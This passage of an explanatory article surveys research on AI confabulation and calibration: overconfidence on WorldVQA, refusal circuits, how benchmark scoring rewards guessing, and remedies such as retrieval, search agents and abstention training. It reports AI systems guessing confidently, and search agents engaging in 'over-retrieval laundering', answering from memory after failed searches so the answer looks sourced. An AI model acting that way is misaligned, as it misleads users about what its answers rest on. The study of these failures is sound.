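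Newer models recognise more. In July 2026, Kimi, Moonshot's model team, published scores on a variant called WorldVQA ForceAnswer: 56.7% for Claude Fable 5, 51.0% for Kimi K3, 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. By October, LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026) listed ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro at 53.0%, from ByteDance's own tests. Scores on the variant may not be comparable with the January results. If, as its name suggests, models must answer every question, the higher scores also don't show whether newer models are better at admitting that they don't know.

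### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked five models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

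If a model states 90% confidence in every answer but is right half of the time, its ECE is 40 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence, so its ECE is zero.

The second measure is a slope, which Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* describes as how sensitive accuracy is to the model's confidence. The ideal slope is 1. With a slope of 0.25, answers given with 20 points more confidence are only about five points more accurate.

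All five models were badly overconfident. Kimi K2.5 did best, with an ECE of 37.9 points and a slope of 0.55. Gemini 3 Pro had 44.0 and 0.54, and GPT-5.1 had 42.3 and 0.40. Qwen3-VL-235B had 69.0 and 0.25, and its reasoning version was only slightly better, at 64.8 and 0.26.

Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of cases, so its confidence scores are nearly useless for deciding which names to check. Only GPT-5.1 gave low scores often. It also declined to answer more often than the other models in the main test, which fits the idea that it has more usable information about what it doesn't know.

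The choice of questions somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence. The test excludes pictures that every model recognises, and many answers about those pictures would have been both confident and correct. A model that was well calibrated on everything its users send would therefore seem overconfident here, but this is unlikely to account for a gap of 69 points. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training data contain too few examples of uncertainty and that later training favours assertive answers, but they did not test either idea.

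### A refusal that familiar names switch off

One explanation comes from Anthropic's research on its own small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how the model arrives at its answers. The researchers studied features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a famous name.

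"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A user's question activates features that lead to a "can't answer" response. If the question contains a familiar name, features for known entities suppress those features, and the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, it replied that it had no record of such a person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known entities, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

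The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the fact being asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that other people wrote. They suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal, even though it did not know any of his papers. It then produced a title that was plausible for someone in his field.

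In *Do I Know This Entity?* (ICLR 2025), Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. They identified separate features for known and unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model decline questions about entities it knew, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about entities that don't exist. Since these interventions changed the model's behaviour in both directions, the features help determine whether it answers.

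These features respond to whether a name is familiar, not whether the answer is true. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extended the work to Arabic, because Ferrando and colleagues had tested only English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and adjusting the features affected that wrong answer too. A mechanism that registers only familiarity can't catch this error, because the Eiffel Tower is a very familiar name.

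### From names to pictures

All of this evidence comes from text. Vo and colleagues studied images and didn't look for features of this kind, but their attribution tree allows an indirect comparison. The largest group of errors was usually unknown facts, which follow the Karpathy pattern with a picture in place of a name. They also found that a model's uncertainty did little to predict its errors about entities it had recognised, as one would expect if familiarity alone is enough to switch off the refusal.

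The film still differs because the user supplies no title. If the model wrongly gives the title of the better-known drama, the known-entity features could respond to that familiar name and keep the refusal off while the model goes on to make up the sale of the farm. This is a conjecture based on the text experiments.

If some models recognise pictures late, the account also predicts that their default refusal will often stay on and that they will decline many questions about pictures. The WorldVQA figures show no such pattern for the models tested. Perhaps familiar objects such as a flag or a string of lanterns can switch off the refusal even when the model hasn't recognised the film. Many VLMs may also lack a strong refusal default, since the original finding concerns a single model.

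### A correction that comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion about the default. They used three sets of text-only questions, some of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in the first set have no definite answer, those in the second come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in the third are missing a document needed to connect two facts.

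From the scores a model gives to possible first tokens, Nguyen and colleagues took the highest among those that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among those that begin a phrase such as "I don't know":

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

The margin is the logit of the top answering token minus that of the top abstaining token, so a positive margin favours answering. In one example, Qwen-3.5-4B has a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which makes the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

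The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. It still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen-3.5-9B to 41% for Gemma-3-4B.

The researchers then split the margin into contributions from each attention head and each MLP. A small set of these components, typically about 5%, had the most influence on the decision. The margin in favour of answering grew over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually declined or answered wrongly. After that, it dropped sharply when the model declined. When the model answered wrongly, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to change the outcome.

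In these models, answering seems to be more like the default, and abstention a late correction. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the components that favour abstention by up to three, wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying the output by 1,000 did not eliminate the wrong answers.

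When the researchers removed the components that supposedly promote answering, the models switched from declining to answering in 31.7% of cases and from answering to declining in only 3.4%, which fits this account poorly. This is partly because the method labels a component as promoting answering if it contributes more to answering on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a component may instead help the model tell the two apart. Removing these components did damage that ability, lowering the average AUROC by 0.17. The late correction is therefore better supported than the idea of a dedicated push to answer.

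The conflict with Lindsey and colleagues may also be smaller than it seems, because a model could handle an unfamiliar name differently from a question without an answer. A "can't answer" feature could also be active early without directly raising the score of any word until the last layers, in which case the margin would not show it. Neither study settles which default a VLM has when given an image.

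Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results do not cover a model that answers "Which film is this?" incorrectly. Their results can show that a model sometimes has a usable signal and fails to act on it. A small classifier that used the individual contributions made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. It is unknown whether the same signal exists when a model mistakes a regional comedy for a drama.

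### Why guessing pays

Neither study explains why training would produce models that behave this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on statistics and on how developers score their models. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

The statistical part concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can avoid false statements if it can tell them from true ones, but arbitrary facts often have no pattern to learn from. For example, a person's name gives no clue to their birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of them wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should do badly on a film that few people outside one country have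 written about.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the way developers score models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 10% chance of correctly naming the film a still comes from can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from declining. On 100 such stills, it would get about ten points by guessing and produce about 90 false titles.

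A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score of a guess is:

p − (1 − p) × penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions, and setting the penalty at t / (1 − t). The expected score is then above zero only if p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and declining otherwise. For the guess with a 10% chance, the results are:

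| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.10 | Answer |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 | Answer |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 | Either |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.80 | Decline |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | Decline |
| 0.90 | 9 | −8.00 | Decline |

The radiology test RadLE 2.0 deducts as many points for a confident mistake as it gives for a correct answer, which in effect sets a confidence threshold of 0.5.

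OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short, text-only factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

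WorldVQA contains a similar pair of models, but there the newer one guesses more. For every 100 questions, GPT-5.2 attempted about 11 more than GPT-5.1, getting 3.5 more right and 7.4 more wrong. GPT-5.2 therefore has higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5.1 scores higher, at −34.7 against −38.6.

Zhou and colleagues also report an F-score, which they intend as a penalty on both excessive refusal and excessive guessing. The published values match this formula:

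F = 2 × correct / (100 + attempted)

An extra guess raises the F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-5.1 has an F-score of 26.7%, so a guess with a 14% chance of being right would raise it slightly, but the 10% guess would not. GPT-5.2 also ranks higher by this measure.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that under right-or-wrong grading, the best strategy is never to abstain. It adds that using language models as judges makes the problem worse, because models learn to sound fluent and confident when that correlates with reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some experimental support for the role of incentives. It reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" in training shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

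Kalai and colleagues don't think more tests for hallucination will solve the problem as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. They want developers of existing benchmarks to change the scoring. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls for "open-rubric" evaluations, in which the instructions to the model include how errors will be scored.

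### What the scoring account leaves open

A threshold works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Suppose the instructions set t at 0.9 and Gemini 3 Pro follows them using the confidence it stated on WorldVQA. It would answer more than 85% of the questions, because its stated confidence on those was at least 95%. If half of these answers were wrong, it would lose an average of four points per answer. Better scoring could push developers to improve calibration, but changing the instructions alone would not.

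Incentives also explain why a model gives a wrong title better than they explain why it invents a story to go with it. WorldVQA's grading instructions allow extra information as long as it doesn't contradict the reference answer, so a model that names a film gets no extra credit for adding a plot, but this scoring doesn't discourage it either. Many invented details aren't answers to test questions. Marcus, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, gives the example of a 2023 output that said he had a pet chicken named Henrietta, though he has never owned a pet chicken. The statistical part of Kalai and colleagues' argument explains such statements more easily than the part about benchmarks does.

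Companies also respond to the same leaderboards in different ways. In WorldVQA, the share of questions that models declined ranged from zero for the larger Qwen models to 16.3% for GPT-5.1, and it fell to 5.4% for GPT-5.2. Scoring may push all developers in one direction, but their training choices clearly matter too, so scoring alone doesn't predict which company's models will guess most.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem better incentives could remove. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, which incentives then amplify. In reply to the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable, OpenAI points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both can be right, because the guarantee can apply only to models meant to be useful. A system that declined every question would never give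 a false answer, but a useful model has to answer some questions without being certain, and it will sometimes misjudge which ones to answer.

OpenAI also argues that avoiding hallucinations doesn't require a large model, because deciding when to decline can be easier for a small one. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but the small models in WorldVQA didn't behave that way. GLM-4.6V-Flash correctly named 14.8% of the pictures and declined to answer for 0.1%.

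### What developers say a model should do

Developers' published rules for model behaviour favour admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document in which the company describes how its models should act, holds that a model should express uncertainty when a question goes beyond its knowledge. The first version, from May 2024, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
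2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and should not express more or less confidence than it has.

These rules apply to images as well as text, and many of the WorldVQA results are poor by OpenAI's ranking. GPT-5.2 declined to answer 5.4% of the questions and gave answers that were marked wrong to 66.6%. Some of those answers may have been vague or hedged, so 66.6% is not the rate at which the model broke the rules.

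The ranking also makes finer distinctions than the scoring of most benchmarks. It separates a hedged wrong answer from a confident one, whereas WorldVQA scores them the same. It places "no answer" above a wrong one, which implies a penalty for errors but doesn't specify its size. A company could therefore follow the ranking and still set the threshold for answering low enough to allow a lot of guessing.

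For the film still, a model that followed these rules could describe the courtyard, the lanterns and the raised glass, then say that it doesn't recognise the film, perhaps naming the better-known drama as a guess. The user would then know that the title needs checking, and might ask someone from the country where the film was made. On WorldVQA, that guess would earn the same score as a confident account of the sale of the farm.

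## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

When a model responds that it can't identify a film, the user avoids a false answer but still doesn't know the title. Other remedies aim for the right answer by giving the model the background knowledge, having it search for that knowledge, or making it work in steps. Each addresses only some causes of confabulation, and most also turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

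### Giving the model an encyclopedia entry

A model that has never learned about a cultural object can be given a description of it. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps, using 1,060 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture shows a particular object. The objects came from communities that speak Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish or Mandarin Chinese. Many questions named something similar to the object in the picture, such as a tambourine when the picture showed a thavil, a South Indian drum. The models answered first without added information, then with a Wikipedia summary of the object named in the question, an example picture of it, or both.

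When answering from memory, most open models did much worse on CROPE than on POPE. LLaVA-1.5's F1, a score that falls with both missed items and false alarms, was 82.2 on POPE and 62.3 on CROPE. GPT-4o scored about 89 on both.

The extra material mostly didn't help the open models, which had at most 11 billion parameters. With the summary, they all answered yes more often. Of the seven that could take several images, only two did better with both the summary and the picture than with neither. The material contained useful information, because people unfamiliar with the objects reached an F1 of 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with the picture and 80.9 with both. Those figures come from a sample of 100 questions and can't be compared directly with the models' scores.

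The right answer to about 65% of the questions was no, so the summary usually described something that wasn't in the picture. The models seem to have given extra yes answers because they fitted the picture to the description. When Nikandrou and colleagues replaced the similar objects with unrelated ones, for example by asking about a drink when the picture showed an animal, the summary helped most models or did little harm. These models could use a description to rule out an unrelated object, but had trouble using it to tell similar objects apart, such as two kinds of drum.

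Later studies found larger gains. *RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions about pictures from eight countries, with and without an excerpt from a Wikipedia article. A separate program, called a retriever, chose the article by ranking articles on how well they matched the picture. The table shows accuracy with no article, with an off-the-shelf retriever, and with one the researchers trained on human judgements of cultural relevance.

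| Model | No article | Off-the-shelf retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.8% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 42.6% | 67.0% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.3% | 78.5% | 81.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.7% | 44.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.3% | 82.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.6% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Average of all 17 | 67.1% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

The gains were uneven, with three small models (Qwen3-VL-2B, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) accounting for about 70% of the total improvement. The researchers suggest that large models had already learned much of what Wikipedia contains, which would explain their small gains but not why GPT-4.1 got worse. Irrelevant articles are a more likely cause of that decline. The off-the-shelf retriever put a relevant article first for 61% of the pictures and the trained one for 72%, so a model that could already answer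 correctly sometimes received a distracting article. Longer excerpts and additional articles brought little further benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Even with relevant text, models may make most of these errors. When Dipto and colleagues gave models a context note for each meme, the notes fixed no more than a third of the errors caused by missing cultural background.

### Searching for what the picture shows

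A user who can't identify a still from a film can't supply an article about it, so the system has to find one. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) describes three kinds of web search that an AI agent can use. Text search takes words and returns webpages, and image search takes words and returns pictures. Reverse image search is the only one that works without a name or a good description. It takes a picture, finds similar ones on the web, and traces them to the pages they came from.

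Many research systems search a fixed collection of pages instead of the web. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) describes the usual procedure. An encoder turns each page's representative image into a list of numbers and does the same with the user's picture. The system picks the pages whose numbers are closest, then ranks the text on those pages more carefully. Matching images first narrows millions of pages to a few, but better ranking can't recover a page that the matching missed.

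Rare subjects cause trouble at the first step. According to *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026), the standard encoders emphasise how alike two pictures look and often miss whether they show the same entity, especially when that entity appears rarely in training data. For the film still, the closest match might be a picture of a different courtyard dinner under paper lanterns.

Newer agents choose their searches as they go. *Learning to Search* (2026) instructs its agent to answer if it has enough evidence, and otherwise to search by text if it can identify the subject and by image if it can't. *ProMSA* (2026) alternates between image and text searches until it has enough evidence, and reports clear improvements over earlier search agents on two sets of questions that require outside knowledge.

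Reverse image search can work very well for a film. In an example from *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), it identified the Evil Queen from *Snow White* in a scene, and webpages then confirmed that Gal Gadot plays her in the new film. But stills from *Snow White* are all over the web, while a comedy that hardly anyone abroad has seen may have only a few, on pages in a language the agent doesn't search.

### Evidence about the wrong thing

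Like the repairs that Vo and colleagues tested, search can return accurate evidence about the wrong thing if the first identification is wrong. Another example in *SimpleSearch-VL* uses a generic picture about songwriting. The agent searched for Taylor Swift's induction into the Songwriters Hall of Fame and answered with her name, but the question was about Ben Peters. Its sources agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the mistake.

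*MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark for search agents on the open web, includes 50 questions that need two steps of retrieval. The first step caused 57.7% of the wrong answers and the second caused 42.3%. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 11 errors out of 26, which are too few to establish that the first step is generally harder. An error in the first step matters more because it can misdirect the second. Text made up 87.7% of the evidence the agents retrieved, and images made up 6.8%.

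Search may increase misidentification. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) examined reports that had failed a check of their visual evidence. Among these, an agent system that searched and wrote long reports made more wrong-entity errors than its base model. Without logs of the intermediate steps, the researchers couldn't tell whether the searches caused these errors.

Supplying the right name doesn't always help if the model also receives a wrong one. *V-Mem* (2026) studied an assistant that answers questions about earlier conversations and pictures. The model that wrote the answers received a generated description of the picture and the text of the conversation about it, but not the picture itself. In all 21 errors that the researchers audited, the conversation contained the right answer, but the model followed the description. For example, it answered "Blue Mosque" when the conversation identified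 the building as Hagia Sophia.

The researchers then told the model to treat the description as a guess. This fixed almost none of these errors, and it lowered the score on 468 questions from 0.895 to 0.745 because the description often named the right thing. A general instruction to distrust identifications therefore lowers the score a lot when most identifications are correct.

A failed search can also make a confabulation look better supported. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) uses the term "over-retrieval laundering" for cases where an agent runs several redundant searches, finds no support for an answer, and then answers from the model's memory anyway. A user who sees the list of searches may assume the answer came from them.

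Reverse image search offers a partial safeguard if the system shows the picture it found next to the user's own. Someone who has seen neither film can still notice that the two stills have different actors and a different courtyard. This wouldn't help when a non-expert can't see the relevant differences, as with two similar moths or a scan that only a radiologist can read.

Searching on every question also leads to unnecessary retrieval. Vo and colleagues point out that many systems retrieve text without first checking whether the model needs it. Their own routed repairs avoid this, but only when the diagnosis is correct.

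### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Developers can also tell a model to work through a problem before answering, which requires no outside source. The findings on this conflict.

Naming the entity first can improve recall. In tests by Venhoff and colleagues, it did so for Pixtral-Large but not for every model. Spelling out the parts of a pun made most models better at rejecting false puns, but also made them reject some real ones. Xu and colleagues' checking prompt most clearly helped Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which rejected 77.6% of the sound-based non-puns, up from 38.7%, and accepted slightly more of the real puns. But the Instruct version's rejection rate fell from 88.1% to 49.5%.

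In M2CQA, however, asking models to reason before judging cultural statements often made them accept more false alternatives. The acceptance rate was higher than with a plain true-or-false prompt in seven of twelve combinations of model and language variety. Only four of these increases were larger than 0.02, all in the two models with extra Arabic training. The largest was for Fanar-Oryx in dialect, from 0.15 to 0.39. For Gemma-3-27B, the rate fell in every variety.

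Mousi and colleagues suggest that reasoning before answering leads a model to explore other interpretations and add conditions that the image doesn't support, while answering first anchors it to what is visible. This fits their star anise example, in which the model rejected a statement they had marked as true. But added conditions should make any statement harder to accept, so they don't explain why models accepted more false ones.

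A written step may help when it produces something specific that the model can use or check. This interpretation fits all three findings, though none of the studies tested it. The model's early layers can look up a name, and a claim that "banana" sounds like "soul" can be compared with how the words actually sound. Open-ended reasoning about whether a lantern represents Diwali may produce nothing like this. The model can write several true sentences about lamps and festivals that each make "Diwali" seem more plausible, without mentioning a detail that separates Diwali from Ramadan.

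The squiggle experiment by Shahgir and colleagues supports this reading, because reasoning lowered accuracy when the models could produce only vague descriptions. Gemma's improvement on M2CQA fits this reading less well, unless its reasoning happened to focus on useful details. The model must also be able to carry out the check. LLaVA may not have been able to, which would explain why Xu and colleagues' prompt made it accept almost every non-pun as a pun.

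A direct test of this interpretation would be to ask models to name a visible detail that distinguishes the festival in an M2CQA statement from similar ones before they judge the statement. If the interpretation is right, they should accept fewer false statements than with open-ended reasoning. However, models can also get such a specific step wrong. For example, a model that starts by incorrectly writing the title of the better-known drama will recall facts about that drama.

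### Teaching a model to decline

When a model can neither recall the answer nor find it by searching, the remaining remedy is to abstain. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, to say "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge to answer.

The researchers first had to find out what LLaVA didn't know. They took questions from InfoSeek, a benchmark about entities in pictures, and used another VLM to select those that had a clear image and a precise answer and required outside knowledge. LLaVA then answered each question ten times, with settings that made its answers vary. A question counted as known if at least seven answers were right, and as unknown otherwise.

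Unlike semantic entropy, this method also detects wrong answers that the model gives every time it is asked. However, researchers need the right answer to every training question.

Next, they paired a preferred response with a rejected one for each of 20,000 training questions:

- For a known question, the preferred response was the correct answer and the rejected one was a refusal.
- For an unknown question, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was the model's most confident wrong answer.

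The simplest training method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to reproduce the preferred responses. The other three, DPO, CPO and ORPO, also use the rejected ones. ORPO, for instance, adds a term based on the odds of each response, p / (1 − p), where p is the response's probability. Training raises the odds of the preferred response relative to those of the rejected one. This makes a refusal more likely than the wrong answer on an unknown question, and the correct answer more likely than a refusal on a known one.

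Song and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 new questions, 60% known and 40% unknown. Their main measure, the Truthful Rate, is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly plus the share that it rightly declined because they were unknown. The table gives both shares for the 7-billion-parameter model. The permissive prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know, one example of an answer and one of a refusal.

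| Training | Correct, plain prompt | Justified refusals, plain prompt | Correct, permissive prompt | Justified refusals, permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 45.5% | 12.4% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 36.8% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 42.8% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 40.0% | 26.5% |

In the untrained model, the permissive prompt raised justified refusals by 10.6 points and lowered correct answers by only 0.3 points. The paper's headline result, a rise in the Truthful Rate from 57.9% to 67.3%, compares the untrained model with the CPO-trained model when both had this prompt. The untrained model scored 47.6% with a plain prompt, so more than half of the total rise to 67.3% came from the permissive prompt alone.

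SFT caused the largest loss of correct answers. With the plain prompt, the SFT model declined about four fifths of the unknown questions but gave a quarter fewer correct answers. In one example, it refused to name a location, Norway, that the untrained model could identify. With the permissive prompt, it gave 39% fewer correct answers. CPO lost only 6% of the correct answers with the permissive prompt, but failed to decline about two fifths of the unknown questions.

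The Truthful Rate counts a refusal the same as a correct answer, so it partly hides this loss. SFT has the highest rate with the plain prompt, at 67.1%, although Song and colleagues describe ORPO's 60.0% as the leading score in that setting. SFT might suit a user who mainly wants to avoid false answers, but it would not suit one who wants as many correct answers as possible.

The training partly carried over to other subjects. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, ORPO raised the Truthful Rate from 56.1% to 63.8%. Song and colleagues also report refusal rates above 90% on blurred photographs and medical images, but those tests counted every refusal as correct, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

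The training also teaches the model to decline some questions it might have answered correctly, a loss the Truthful Rate doesn't capture. "Unknown" covers an entity the model doesn't recognise, a fact it never learned, and a fact it knows but can't recall from the picture. In the last case, writing down the entity's name first might have produced the right answer. Trying the question with the entity named in text before labelling the picture question as unknown would avoid some of these losses.

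### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that models often have internal information about whether a question is answerable but answer even when it isn't. Their benchmark, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable because the evidence isn't visible. When simply asked the questions, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%.

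When He and Chen instead asked whether each question was answerable, the models correctly identified 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable ones. But the closed models also labelled almost a third of the answerable questions as unanswerable, whereas they had attempted 98% of those when asked to answer them.

He and Chen found a direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal states that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging answerability (AUROC 0.92). The same direction separated them almost as well when the model was just answering (AUROC 0.90). They suspect that training rewards answers so heavily that this signal has little effect on what the model writes.

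One remedy, Rep2Act, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it writes its reasoning and response. A small classifier estimates answerability from the model's internal states. The system combines this estimate with the model's own preference between two letters, A for answerable and U for unanswerable, and inserts the winning letter. Training also penalises text that would fit the opposite letter equally well, because models sometimes chose U and then answered the question.

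On the 300 test questions, Rep2Act raised the 3B model's share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 56.67% to 86.33%. Always answering would score 50%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 76.67%, about ten points below Rep2Act. Accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by less than one point.

The result may not carry over to confabulation. In VAD-R, visual evidence is missing, whereas the still from the film shows everything clearly and the model lacks knowledge. The internal signal for missing knowledge also seems weaker, since Vo and colleagues' probes predicted errors about recognised entities only moderately well. Even for missing evidence, the gains shrank outside the training data. On two other sets of unanswerable questions, Rep2Act made the right decision 57% and 55% of the time, only four to five percentage points more often than the untrained model.

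A refusal can itself contain a confabulation. One method that He and Chen compared with theirs inserts a fixed apology whenever it classifies a question as unanswerable, then lets the model complete the sentence with a reason. It decided correctly whether to answer 81.33% of the time, but the content of its responses was correct only 26.00% of the time, compared with 30.00% for the untrained model. It often declined correctly but gave a false explanation of what was missing.

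### What it costs to decline a fifth of the questions

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and withhold its lowest-confidence answers. This reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, but may also lower the error rate. How well it works depends on whether wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than correct ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about pictures and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its developer then makes it decline the 20 questions it is least certain about, so coverage falls to 80%. The table shows three possible outcomes.

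| Link between certainty and accuracy | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Errors among the 80 remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 32 (40%) |
| Partial | 5 | 15 | 25 (31%) |
| Perfect | 0 | 20 | 20 (25%) |

If there is no link between the questions the model declines and those it would get wrong, it gives 8 fewer wrong answers, but each remaining answer is as likely to be wrong as before. With a partial link, the user avoids 15 wrong answers but loses 5 right ones. Even with a perfect link, 20 errors remain, because the model had 40 wrong answers and declined only 20 questions.

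Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose, the change in the total score is:

penalty × wrong answers withheld − right answers withheld

In the partial case, declining to answer is worthwhile once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 5/15, or a third of a point. With no link, the penalty would have to exceed 12/8, or 1.5 points. Declining might be acceptable for a museum guide in the partial case, and could be justified for a medical tool even with no link.

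In the refusal training by Song and colleagues, with the permissive prompt, SFT lost roughly 0.73 correct answers for each justified refusal it added, while CPO lost roughly 0.22. However, SFT added twice as many refusals.

Stated confidence is a poor basis for choosing which answers to withhold. On WorldVQA, Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of 95% or more so often that, if it withheld the fifth of its answers with the lowest stated confidence, at least a quarter of those withheld would still be at or above 95%.
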